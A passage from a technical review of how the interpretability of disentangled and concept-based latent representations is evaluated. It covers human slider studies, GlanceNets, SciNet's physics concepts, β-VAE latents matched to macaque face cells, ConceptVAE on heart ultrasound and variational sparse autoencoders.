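In their task, the participant sees two pictures from the same decoder and one slider for each latent. Each question works as follows:

1. The program takes two sets of latent values, usually the codes of two images from outside the training data, and decodes both. One picture is the starting point and the other is the target.
2. The participant moves the sliders, and the decoder immediately redraws the starting picture. The screen shows how closely it agrees with the target.
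3. The question counts as solved at 90% agreement, or 75% for handwritten digits.
4. After 30 seconds of active effort (45 for digits), the participant may skip the question.

Since the decoder itself produced the target, some setting of the sliders always reproduces it exactly, even if the model reconstructs real images badly.

A person can name a traversal by finding a plausible word for a row of pictures, and nobody checks whether the word predicts anything. A person using sliders has to decide which latent to move, in which direction and how far, and sees immediately when their idea of what a latent does is wrong. The slider task also involves all the latents together, so it shows when one slider's effect depends on the positions of the others.

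People can still solve a question without understanding the model, by moving one slider at a time and watching the agreement rise. But this is slow, so Ross and colleagues recorded the time taken and a difficulty rating from 1 to 7, as well as the share of questions solved. They also added up the squared difference between the two pictures over the time spent on the question. This accumulated error is large when someone spends a long time far from the target.

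### Drawn shapes and curves

The synthetic data were dSprites and Sinelines, a set of curves that each add a sine wave to a straight line. A curve has five factors: slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. The team compared a plain autoencoder, an ordinary VAE and a decoder whose latents were the recorded factors, all with five latents. For each dataset, 15 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered five questions about each model. The averages were:

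| Dataset and model | MIG | DCI | Solved | Seconds per question | Accumulated error (thousands) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.14 | 15% | 81 | 56 | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.09 | 0.40 | 51% | 97 | 60 | 6.2 |
| dSprites, recorded factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 49 | 24 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.03 | 0.21 | 34% | 99 | 164 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.15 | 0.40 | 63% | 53 | 60 | 4.1 |
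| Sinelines, recorded factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 70 | 52 | 4.0 |

On both datasets, people solved more questions with the more disentangled models. The other measures were less consistent for the VAE, although its DCI was 0.40 on both datasets. On Sinelines, it was about as easy to use as the recorded factors, but on dSprites, people took as long with it as with the autoencoder, and it seemed almost as hard to use.

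Comments from students who thought aloud during the tasks suggest a reason. In the Sinelines VAE, one latent controlled slope and another controlled vertical shift, and a student quickly worked out both. In the dSprites VAE, two latents moved the shape diagonally, which another student could describe but found confusing to use. How much entanglement bothers people may therefore depend on which factors are mixed and how.

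People left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved even with the recorded factors. A low completion rate is therefore informative only when compared with the rates for other models.

### Reading one latent at a time

Another 60 participants did a task closer to how researchers read traversals. They saw a picture and judged whether one latent was low, medium or high. For reference, they had either traversals or groups of example pictures for the three levels.

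This task did not reliably separate the models. With example pictures of the curves, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the recorded factors, so the autoencoder, the most entangled model, looked the most interpretable. The students said they had picked the reference pictures that looked most similar, without working out what the latent meant. Some recorded factors are also hard to read from still pictures. A rotation close to 0 degrees looks almost the same as one close to 360, though one counts as low and the other as high.

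### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, the team recruited 105 people, 15 for each of seven models, and gave them seven questions each. Five of the models had five latents. They were an autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE (which penalises dependence between latents) and a second β-TCVAE that also received the digit's label as an extra latent:

| Model | Solved | Accumulated error (thousands) | Difficulty | Reconstruction error |
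|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 15.7 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary VAE | 40% | 18.6 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 21.3 | 5.7 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 16.0 | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 6.3 | 3.4 | 20.8 |

Ten students also tried the autoencoder and both β-TCVAEs while thinking aloud. All ten found the β-TCVAE with labels easier to understand than the autoencoder, largely because they could choose the digit directly. Eight found the β-TCVAE without labels easier than the autoencoder.

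The students could write a name beside each slider. For the model with labels, they often agreed. They called the extra latent "number", "digit" or "class", and most of the names for one of the other latents mentioned rotation or skew. For the β-TCVAE without labels, the names for a single latent included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1". One student had a sense of what some of this model's latents did but could not put it into words. People may thus be able to use a latent without agreeing on what it represents, but such a latent is not a concept that people can name. In the models with ten latents, several students marked the same sliders "nothing" or "ignore", and those latents did have little effect.

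### From synthetic scores to real images

Ross and colleagues conclude that methods known to improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier to understand on real data. The β-TCVAE without labels is the best evidence for this, since people solved 62% of its questions and only 38% of the autoencoder's. The ordinary VAE is evidence against it, because it had almost no advantage over the autoencoder on digits, although it was more disentangled on both synthetic datasets and people solved more questions with it there. The best model had digit labels, so we can learn little about unsupervised learning from its success.

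The β-TCVAE result is also uncertain. With 15 people per model, its difference of 24 percentage points from the autoencoder has a standard error of about 9 points (p ≈ 0.01). Ross and colleagues set a significance threshold of 0.00011 because they ran 435 statistical tests, so the difference is far from significant by their standard. The study also tested only one trained network per method. Since disentanglement depends heavily on the random seed, another β-TCVAE might have been much harder or easier to use. Solving this problem would require more networks per method rather than more participants.

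The β-TCVAE may also have been easier to match by chance. It reconstructed digits worst, so its pictures probably varied less, and random slider movements would more often come close to the target. Ross and colleagues respond to this explanation by noting that people did better with the labelled model even though it reconstructed digits more accurately. That is a good argument that chance doesn't explain everything, but chance may still have given the β-TCVAE an advantage over the autoencoder.

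However, the team excluded anyone who solved none of the digit questions, which made hard models look easier. With ten latents, they kept only 42% of the participants who used the autoencoder, compared with 88% for the model with labels. Counting the excluded participants as solving nothing would have lowered the completion rates from 35% to about 15% for the autoencoder and from 71% to about 62% for the labelled model.

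There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people can tell very entangled models from very disentangled ones, but much weaker evidence that an unsupervised penalty makes latents usable. Like a traversal, the task tests only the decoder. It also may not work for larger codes, since Ross and colleagues doubt that people could handle many tens or hundreds of sliders at once. *GANSlider* (2022) used the same kind of task to study how people control image generators with different sliders.

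### Alignment with the user's concepts

Ross and colleagues measured whether people could use a code without defining what makes it usable. Marconato, Passerini and Teso, in *GlanceNets* (2022), propose a definition: latents are interpretable if they mean the same thing as the concepts the user already has. Since nobody can observe a user's concepts directly, they assume that some of the factors behind the data are familiar to the user and can stand in for them. The latents are then aligned with these factors if they meet two conditions:

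- Disentanglement: fixing a factor fixes its latent, whatever the other factors do.
- Monotonicity: as the factor increases, its latent always moves in the same direction.

The definition adds a requirement of monotonicity. Suppose a latent depends only on the size of a drawn shape, but arranges the six sizes in the order 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3. This latent is disentangled, and its MIG could be 1, because mutual information ignores order. But someone moving its slider would see the shape alternately shrink and grow. Alignment is more lenient than MIG, though, in allowing several latents to represent the same factor.

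Marconato and colleagues also point out that mixing is not always harmful. If a user rotates a pair of coordinate axes, the new axes may be just as intuitive. The student who struggled with diagonal movement is slight evidence that people do not always find rotated axes easy, although the movement in that model was also nonlinear.

The impossibility theorem does not rule out unsupervised alignment with methods that restrict the model, so they go too far when they cite it to argue that alignment is impossible without supervision. But a weaker version of their claim is hard to avoid. When people can describe the same images in several ways, as with colour, unlabelled images contain no information about which description a particular user prefers, so the user has to provide that information.

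GlanceNets are VAEs whose prior depends on the image's class. Some of their latents are trained to match labelled concepts, which aligns them with those concepts. Marconato and colleagues compared their GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts first and then use them to predict the class. With equal numbers of labels, GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons. On dSprites and MPI3D, labelling 1% of the images was enough for high alignment, but on CelebA both methods did poorly with so few labels.

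Labels don't guarantee that a latent carries only the information its name suggests. In one experiment, the team trained models on images of the digits 4 and 5, with one labelled latent for each. A classifier then used these two latents to predict whether other digits were odd or even. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect accuracy, it scored about 28% with a concept bottleneck model and about 30% with a GlanceNet that lacked its filter for unfamiliar images. The filter reduced this to about 2% by rejecting most of the new digits, so it prevented misuse of the latents but did not change what they encoded.

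The GlanceNets paper reports no test with people. It measures alignment with a version of DCI that uses a linear predictor, with recorded factors in place of the user's concepts. On CelebA, the team used only ten of the forty labelled attributes, chosen because concept bottleneck models could fit them well. The results therefore show that GlanceNets recover a dataset's labels, but not whether users would find the latents easier to understand.

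### Yes-or-no concepts

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), in which each latent is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The model needs no concept labels, but it needs class labels because it is also a classifier. Its objective adds the log-probability of the correct class to the usual reconstruction and KL terms.

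For each concept, the encoder computes a vector of 128 numbers and compares it with a learned prototype. The comparison gives a probability that the concept is present, and a random draw turns this into 0 or 1. The decoder receives the whole vector if the result is 1 and zeros if it is 0.

The prior gives every concept the same probability of being present, for example 0.2. An ordinary KL term would pull the encoder's probability towards 0.2 for every image, even though the probability of a flower, say, should be near 1 for images that contain one and near 0 for the rest. De Santis and colleagues therefore average the probabilities over a batch before comparing them with the prior. If the encoder gives a concept a probability of 1 in 20 of 100 images and 0 in the other 80, the average is 0.2 and the penalty is zero. The ordinary KL term would give a penalty of about 0.5 nats per image, which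 equals the information these probabilities provide about the images. Averaging removes the penalty for storing this information and penalises only how often each concept appears. With this change, the objective is no longer a true lower bound on the log-likelihood.

In one experiment on handwritten digits, the only class labels were "odd" and "even", yet the model's ten concepts largely corresponded to the ten digits. The F1 score for this match, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method. On bird photographs, the score was only 0.55, though still the highest.

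De Santis and colleagues then ran a study in which 72 people answered 18 questions each. Half of the questions were about the LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier method that also learns concepts without concept labels. The participants did three things:

- They looked for an intruder among five images, four of which represented the same concept.
- They chose an image to complete a set of four.
- They named a set of images in one or two words.

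An intruder test also exists for words. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of "one", "two", "three" and "elephant", where "elephant" is the intruder.

People were up to 25% more accurate with the LCBM than with BotCL at finding the intruder, and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set. Different people also chose more similar names with the LCBM. These results are direct evidence that people recognise what the sets of images have in common. Most work on unsupervised latents lacks such evidence. But the study did not include an ordinary VAE or a β-VAE, so it doesn't show whether yes-or-no latents are easier to understand than continuous ones.

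The questions also used the images that activated a concept most strongly. People may recognise a concept from its clearest examples even if the model often detects it in the wrong images. One concept that seemed to represent trucks was also active for a picture of a turtle. Some concepts grouped images by their light or dark backgrounds, which people can recognise but may not want in an explanation of why a picture shows a cat. A "yes" for a concept can also mean more than the concept's name suggests, because the 128 numbers behind it may hold details such as a vehicle's colour and size.

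People can sometimes pass such tests by elimination. In an example from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants had to choose which of two images contained a feature. They could tell from the reference images that the feature was not corn, so they could pick the other image without knowing what the feature was. The paper describes a control that replaces the informative examples with images that reveal little about the feature. If the task measures only understanding, accuracy should then fall to 50%. De Santis and colleagues describe no such control. An untrained network is another useful comparison. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) included one when it tested whether people could detect features learned without labels. It had 35 participants each for the untrained and unsupervised networks, but neither network was a VAE.

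### Evaluation without known factors

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose measures that require neither recorded factors nor tests with people. Their model, bfVAE, combines a target for the KL term with a penalty on total correlation. Their main way of interpreting its latents turns the traversal into a table of numbers:

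1. Run a traversal of one latent, starting from an encoded input.
2. Measure how much each feature of the decoder's output varies. A feature is a pixel in an image or a column in a table of data.
3. Average over many inputs, and repeat for every latent.
4. Train the model several times, match up the latents that affect the same features, and average the results.

The table lists how strongly each latent affects each feature. For small changes, each entry is proportional to the square of the corresponding entry in the decoder's Jacobian. Like a traversal, this method depends on the decoder, so Lang and colleagues also use a sparse regression that relates the input features to the encoder's means. Averaging over many inputs and several training runs removes the temptation to show only the best traversal.

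The latent space separation index (LSSI) then measures how little the latents overlap. For two latents, it adds up the absolute differences between their effects on each feature and divides by their total effects. If one latent affects three features with strengths 3, 1 and 0, and another with strengths 0, 1 and 3, the result is 6/8 = 0.75. Identical effects would give 0, and effects on entirely different features would give 1. The full score averages over pairs of latents and is lower if the latents miss many features or if a few latents dominate.

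This works best when each concept has its own features. On two simulated tables built from four and six factors, bfVAE scored 0.89 and 0.91. On photographs of celebrities it scored only 0.12, still more than twice the score of any of the five other VAEs compared. However, overlap in pixels is a poor measure of overlap in meaning. In dSprites, horizontal and vertical position affect nearly the same pixels when averaged over many images, so even a perfectly disentangled code would probably have a very low LSSI.

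Lang and colleagues assigned the latents' meanings themselves and report no test with people. In data on white wine, they interpreted a latent that affected fixed acidity, citric acid and pH as the wine's acidity, which seems uncontroversial. They associated another, which affected density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide, with flavour, but a winemaker might well disagree. In the celebrity photographs, they found latents for sex, hair, head angle and background, and one that combined skin tone with illumination. Most people would regard skin tone and illumination as separate concepts, but the LSSI cannot detect that one latent mixes them because it only measures overlap between latents.

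## Latents compared with physics and with brain cells

Latents can be compared with quantities from physics and with the responses of brain cells, as well as with the factors that a dataset's makers chose. Physicists settled on quantities such as angular momentum long before anyone trained a VAE, and the way cells in a monkey's brain respond to faces doesn't depend on how a collection of photographs is labeled.

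### A network that answers questions

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) modified the VAE to answer questions about a physical system. Their network, SciNet, has an encoder that turns an observation, such as a series of positions, into a few latents. The decoder receives the latents and a question, such as a time, and has to output the answer, such as the position at that time. An ordinary autoencoder is the special case in which the correct answer is always the observation itself.

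Each training example consists of an observation, a question and the correct answer. The cost is that of a β-VAE, with the answer in place of the reconstruction:

cost = (answer − correct answer)² + β × KL term.

The weights are small, such as β = 0.001 for a pendulum, but the output also has few dimensions. A pendulum's position is one number, whereas a dSprites image has 4,096 pixels. With this loss function, the threshold for linear models implies that a latent stays active if it explains more than β/2 of the variance in the answer, in squared units of the answer. For β = 0.001 and positions in metres, that is a standard deviation of about 2 centimetres.

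SciNet is not fully unsupervised because it needs correct answers to its training questions. These can be easy to get, since a pendulum's later positions only have to be measured. Nobody tells the network which quantities matter, but the choice of questions determines what is worth storing. If every question were about how fast the swings die down, the encoder would not need to store how often the pendulum swings.

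### The damped pendulum

A damped pendulum swings with a steadily shrinking amplitude. In the simulations of Iten and colleagues, its position at time t was

x(t) = e^(−bt/2) cos(ωt), with ω = √(κ − b²/4).

The spring constant κ varied from 5 to 10 and the damping factor b from 0.5 to 1. The mass, starting amplitude and phase stayed fixed. SciNet received 50 positions from the first 5 seconds and had to predict the position at any time up to 10 seconds.

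The model had three latents. After training on 95,000 examples, one latent followed b almost linearly and hardly depended on κ, and another followed κ almost linearly and did not depend on b. The third was nearly constant, so it was inactive. The typical prediction error was below 2% of the starting amplitude.

The team attribute the separation to statistical independence, since they varied κ and b independently. But the experiments on rotated latents showed that independence alone does not determine the axes. This pendulum also meets the other conditions that help a VAE with a diagonal covariance separate factors. Raising κ makes the pendulum swing faster, while raising b mainly makes the swings shrink faster. In the middle of both ranges, the resulting changes in the trajectory are nearly orthogonal, at about 98°. By a linear estimate, varying κ over its range also changes the trajectory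 three to four times as much as varying b over its range, so the two factors are not equally strong.

The pendulum resembles dSprites as a test of disentanglement, because κ and b are the two properties the researchers varied. They acknowledge that their results assume uncorrelated sampling and that separating correlated quantities would require further criteria.

### When a combination is the right answer

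In another simulation, a free particle hits a particle that rotates on the end of a rod. SciNet received both paths before the collision as its observation. The question gave the free particle's path afterwards, and SciNet had to predict the rotating particle's position. A physicist would solve this with the conservation of angular momentum, and SciNet's only latent closely followed the total angular momentum. Its typical error was below 4% of the rod's length, even with noise in the measured positions.

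The masses and the rod's length were all 1, so the total angular momentum was numerically equal to the rotating particle's angular velocity minus one component of the free particle's velocity. A score based on having a separate latent for each velocity would penalise this code, although the code contains exactly the information needed to answer the question. The KL term had no effect on this result because β was 0, and the team created the bottleneck by allowing only one latent.

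For quantum systems, the SciNet researchers counted the latents instead of interpreting each one. SciNet received the outcome probabilities of some measurements and had to predict those of another. Its error fell as latents were added, up to two for one quantum bit and six for a pair, the numbers of parameters that quantum theory requires. This check could work for a system that nobody understands yet, since it needs no guess about what each latent means. The individual latents were hard to interpret, partly because some of the parameters are cyclic, like an angle, and a continuous encoder cannot represent a full circle with a single number.

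### From Earth's view to the Sun's

In the best-known example, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict both week by week, at first for 20 weeks and later in training for 50. The data were 3,665 weekly observations, simulated with circular orbits over the lifetime of Copernicus.

For this task, Iten and colleagues restricted how the latents could change over time. The encoder computed two latents for the first week, and for each following week the network could only add a learned constant to each latent. The same decoder turned each week's latents into the two directions.

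Seen from Earth, the direction of Mars does not change at a constant rate, and Mars even appears to move backwards when Earth overtakes it. Seen from the Sun, both planets advance steadily, Earth by about 6.9° a week and Mars by about 3.7°. The encoder therefore had to convert the directions seen from Earth into quantities that change as steadily as the angles around the Sun. The trained network predicted both directions with a typical error below 0.4% of a full circle.

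One summary in the paper describes the two latents as the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, but its plots show linear combinations of these angles. Either the angles or their combinations would satisfy the rule about time, because both advance at a constant rate. For example, the sum of the angles advances by 10.6° a week and their difference by 3.2°. Together, SciNet's two latents contain the same information as the two angles, but neither latent is one of the angles a textbook would use.

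The conversion was also easier for the Sun than for Mars. The Sun's direction from Earth is opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun, so one of the two inputs already gave Earth's angle, offset by half a turn, and only the angle of Mars had to be calculated.

The researchers recognised the result because they knew what to look for. They plotted the latents against the angles around the Sun and saw a linear relationship, but an astronomer before Copernicus would have had no reason to make that plot. They had also chosen the rule about time themselves, because physicists generally prefer variables that change simply. They acknowledge that it is still hard to learn from an entirely new representation, and suggest searching for formulas that relate the latents to the observations. However, they report that SciNet worked on every example they tried, so they did not select only the successes.

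### Latents and single face cells

Monkeys and people have patches of cortex, called face patches, whose cells respond more to faces than to other objects. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked whether single cells in these patches respond to the same properties as single latents of a β-VAE. They used existing recordings of 159 cells in the face patch AM, made while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces.

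The team trained 400 β-VAEs on mirror images of nearly the same photographs, using 40 values of β and ten random starts for each. Without using labels or brain data, they kept 51 models with high scores on Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), which favours latents that reappear when training is repeated.

To compare a model with the cells, the researchers predicted each cell's firing rate from all the latents, using a regression that sets many weights to zero. Their alignment score is the completeness part of DCI, with cells in place of factors. It uses entropy in the same way as the disentanglement part, but it measures whether each cell depends on a single latent rather than whether each latent helps predict only one factor.

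If a model has ten latents and one has 90% of the weight in a cell's prediction and another has 10%, that cell scores 0.86. If all ten have equal weights, it scores 0.

Higgins and colleagues compared the β-VAEs with eight alternatives:

- a plain autoencoder and an ordinary VAE;
- PCA and independent component analysis;
- a classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE, trained to recognise the 2,100 faces;
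- VGG-Face, a larger face-recognition network, in two versions;
- the active appearance model, which describes faces using 80 landmarks placed by hand on every photograph.

The β-VAEs had higher alignment scores than all of them and matched a ceiling that the team obtained by treating small groups of real cells as a model's latents. When the team replaced the cells with random mixtures of cells, the scores fell sharply. The β-VAEs' axes therefore matched those of individual cells, which is a stronger result than containing the same information as the cells. Across all 400 β-VAEs, the correlation between UDR and alignment was 0.96.

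### Rebuilding a face from twelve cells

The alignment score lets one latent match many cells. For a stricter test, Higgins and colleagues paired each latent with a different cell, choosing the pairs to maximize the sum of their correlations. They then estimated each latent from its cell's activity while the monkeys looked at 62 faces absent from the models' training data, and passed the estimates to the decoder.

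The β-VAE needed 12 cells to produce recognisable faces, while the ordinary VAE used 27 and the autoencoder 30. Its estimated latents were also closer to the true ones than any other model's, though the advantage over the plain autoencoder was small (p = 0.02). The 300 people who ranked the reconstructed faces preferred the β-VAE's to the autoencoder's, but their rankings of the β-VAE's and the ordinary VAE's faces did not differ significantly.

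Another 300 people chose labels for 11 of the β-VAE's latents from 17 options, such as age, gender and smiling. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, with a range of 11% to 71%, compared with about 12% expected by chance. People often divided their votes between related labels, such as gender and hair length. So some latents that match cells are easy to name, but many are not.

### How far the match goes

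The alignment score measures how concentrated the prediction is, not how accurate it is, so a latent can score highly without explaining most of a cell's activity. A single latent explained more than half as much variance as all 50 numbers of the best active appearance model in only about 10% of the cells. The β-VAEs also found only a few of the ways faces differ, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of photographs.

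Some of the p-values are below 10⁻⁴⁰, but they come from tests that treat the trained networks as the sample. They are strong evidence that other random starts would give the same result, but no evidence about other monkeys, because every network was compared with the same cells from two animals.

The way the team selected models also favoured the β-VAE. They kept the β-VAEs that were most disentangled according to UDR, but chose the autoencoders and ordinary VAEs by how well they met their training objectives. Since UDR predicted alignment so well, choosing the ordinary VAEs by UDR might have narrowed the gap.

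The comparison leaves out an important alternative, a network trained to classify objects in general. *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021) compared models by how well they explained the responses of the same cells overall. The active appearance model did better than every other model except CORnet-Z, a network trained to classify ordinary objects, which tied with it on some sets of faces. Networks trained to identify faces did poorly, partly because they respond less than the cells do to things like lighting. Both kinds of classifier in the alignment study were trained to identify faces, so their low scores are weak evidence of how a network trained on objects in general would do.

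*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues instead that networks and brains share axes because a sufficiently hard task has so few good solutions that even the tuning of single units is largely determined. On this view, a network's units could match face cells even if disentangling is not the brain's goal. The β-VAE is still a more plausible account of learning than a classifier in one respect, since an infant monkey sees many faces but gets few labels.

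### Cells that change what they respond to

Matching a latent to a cell assumes that the cell responds to one fixed property. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face cells can change their tuning within a single response. Doris Tsao, who studies face patches, co-authored both this paper and the β-VAE study.

The team showed macaques faces and other objects and calculated, in 20-millisecond steps, which direction in a space of visual features made each cell fire most. At first, the cells responded most to the features that distinguish faces from other objects. Then their preferred direction changed abruptly, but only for faces. In AM, 57% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning along the main dimensions, and they began to respond to finer differences between individual faces. A decoder trained on the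 early responses failed completely on the late ones.

Higgins and colleagues counted all the spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds after each photograph appeared, which combines the two phases. A cell that matched the latent for smiling matched it on average over that period, and its early response may have had a different meaning. Shi and colleagues did not test β-VAE latents, so their result does not directly refute the match. The latents might even match the late responses better than they match the average. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay argues that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell always responds to a stimulus in the same way.

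A label based only on faces may also be incomplete. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that face cells' responses to hundreds of non-face objects contained information about the cells' tuning that their responses to faces did not.

The evidence in people is less direct. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used disentangled latents to predict brain scans. The latents predicted the scans well, and human raters could interpret most of them. But each point in these scans combines the activity of many cells, so the study does not test whether single latents match single cells.

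### Heart ultrasound without a list of concepts

In medicine, an unsupervised method would be most useful where nobody has labelled the structures in the images. In *ConceptVAE*, Ciusdel, Serban and Passerini (2025) trained a VAE on 72,500 ultrasound images of the heart without specifying which structures it should find.

The method divides an image into a grid of 16 by 20 positions. For each position, the encoder gives the probabilities of 16 possible concepts, and a random draw selects one. The encoder then adds eight continuous numbers for the local style, such as texture. The decoder has to rebuild the image from the concepts and styles, and a blurred version of it from the concepts alone. Without that second task, the network could encode all the information in the style and leave the concepts meaningless.

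The KL term pulls the concept probabilities towards a uniform distribution. One concept is reserved for the black background, so being certain of any other adds ln 15, or 2.7 nats, to the penalty at that position. A second KL penalty applies to the average over a batch of images and pushes the network to use all 15 concepts equally often. Other penalties favour concepts that cover several neighbouring positions and that stay the same when the image is rotated, stretched or blurred. Although there are no labels, these penalties reflect a good deal of human judgement about what a concept should be like.

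After training, the researchers laid the concept maps over the images and looked for matching anatomy. One concept covered pools of blood, another the outer wall of the left ventricle, and two the septum, the wall between the two sides of the heart. When they swapped the outer-wall concept with one of the septum concepts, the two walls seemed to change places in the decoded image. Some concepts had no clear anatomical meaning and mainly adjusted the shapes of their neighbours.

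### Checking the heart concepts

Ciusdel and colleagues checked the concepts against anatomical labels they had not used in training. In one test, they took a landmark, such as the tip of the left ventricle, in an image of a filled heart and searched for the same place in images of contracted hearts. A match had to come from the same recording. Searching with only the concept probabilities around each point gave an average precision of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for VICReg, a standard method of learning from unlabelled images.

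They also trained a simple linear model to outline the heart's chambers. The table gives the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and the true outlines coincide:

| Input to the linear model | One grid position | 5 × 5 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Style | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Concepts and style | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| Concepts and style, untrained network | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| VICReg | 0.81 | – |

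The concepts contain more anatomical information than the style does, as intended. But a single concept doesn't reliably indicate which chamber it lies in. This makes sense, since a concept for blood fits every chamber, and only the surrounding concepts distinguish the left ventricle from the right. With concepts and style together, ConceptVAE scores well below VICReg when the linear model uses a single position, but slightly above it, at 0.83, when the model uses 3 × 3 positions.

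The last test used a view of the heart that was absent from ConceptVAE's training images but present in VICReg's. ConceptVAE located the aortic valve more precisely than VICReg (0.79 against 0.67), but was slightly worse when it also had to tell whether the valve was open or closed (0.36 against 0.38). Without the style, performance on that distinction fell severely, so a property that matters to doctors was not among the 16 concepts.

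Nobody had specified these concepts in advance, but the ones the researchers could name were familiar parts of the heart. As with SciNet, recognising them required existing knowledge. The paper does not report asking cardiologists to name the concepts independently, or comparing training runs to see whether the same 16 would appear again.

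## Variational sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers also search language models for concepts without using labels. When a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. To find the concepts in these vectors, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of VAEs.

### Many latents, few of them on

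An SAE usually has more latents than the activation vector has numbers, but only a few are nonzero for any one token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain this design in *Position* by observing that a large body of text involves very many concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few. For example, early SAEs had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers, and these latents can stay at zero for most tokens. By contrast, the VAEs trained on dSprites had about ten latents, all available for every image, which suits drawn shapes because they always have a size and a position.

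The standard design, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), has a one-layer encoder and a linear decoder:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vf + c.

Here x is the activation vector, f contains the latents, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of V is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction x̂, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂. To keep f sparse, training either adds an L1 penalty, λ Σ|fᵢ|, or uses a top-k rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero.

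Unlike a Gaussian prior, an L1 penalty changes when a code is rotated. For example, rotating a token's code of (2, 0) by 45° gives (1.41, 1.41), which raises the sum of absolute values from 2 to 2.83 but leaves the sum of squares at 4. Training an SAE with this penalty therefore favors one set of axes, even though its encoder adds no noise.

An SAE outputs one value per latent instead of a distribution, and it has no KL term or explicit prior. But Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that the sparsity penalty acts as a prior. With Gaussian noise in the activations, minimising the squared error plus the penalty means looking for the most probable code under a prior that favours sparse codes. For vision models, this prior also treats neighbouring patches of an image as independent. When the team replaced it with one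 that links neighbouring patches, the SAEs recovered the concepts in synthetic data better in 288 of 300 settings.

### What the KL term was meant to add

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a top-k SAE with the noise and KL term of a VAE. In their variational SAE (vSAE), the encoder outputs a mean μ for each latent, adds Gaussian noise of size σ, and passes only the k largest noisy values to the decoder.

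They first hoped that noise would organise the dictionary. If each latent's value covers a range instead of a single point, latents with similar directions are easier to confuse, so training might push them apart. The revised paper makes a more precise argument based on capacity. A latent with noise of size σ can carry at most

½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats

of information about the input, where Var(μ) is the variance of its mean across tokens. With Var(μ) = 1, the limit is 0.35 nats for σ = 1 and 1.63 nats for σ = 0.2. An ordinary SAE latent has no such limit, because the decoder receives its exact value. Baker and Li hoped that limited capacity would favour latents for general concepts.

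### With fixed variance, an ordinary squared penalty

In the released version of the vSAE, the variance is fixed at 1. The KL cost of a latent, ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1), then reduces to ½μ², and the total for a token is

½‖μ‖²,

half the sum of the squared means. This is an ordinary squared penalty, also known as an L2 penalty. With the variance fixed, the released code also draws no noise. The value σ = 1 appears only in the formula for the KL term, so the capacity limit does not apply.

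A squared penalty is a poor substitute for an L1 penalty because its gradient shrinks as a latent approaches zero. It therefore reduces large values without switching many latents off. In their first experiments, Baker and Li found that the KL term alone didn't make the code sparse, so they added the top-k rule.

The squared penalty can also favour splitting a concept across latents. If the decoder's columns have length 1, one latent with value 2 reconstructs the same vector as two latents with the same direction and value 1 each. The sum of squares is 4 for the single latent but 2 for the pair, whereas an L1 penalty would be 2 in both cases. Baker and Li therefore conclude that the squared penalty does nothing to favour general concepts.

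To test whether the fixed-variance vSAE was a top-k SAE with a squared penalty, they compared two independently written programs. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on activations from a small one-layer language model, and the top-k rule kept 256 latents per token. They ran each version with 13 random seeds.

At first, the two programs gave different results because they differed in five details:

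- whether the KL weight rose gradually at the start of training;
- how the encoder used its bias;
- the initial scale of the decoder;
- whether the program removed part of the decoder's gradient;
- the distribution of the initial weights.

With the first two details matched, the vSAE explained more variance than the SAE with a squared penalty, by 5.7 standard deviations. When the decoder's scale was also matched, the vSAE explained less, by 16.5 standard deviations. Results varied so little between seeds that even a small difference can span many standard deviations. With all five details matched, the gap was 0.3 standard deviations, and the two models did not differ significantly on any of four measures: explained variance, how well the language model worked with the reconstructed activations, and two counts of nearly unused latents.

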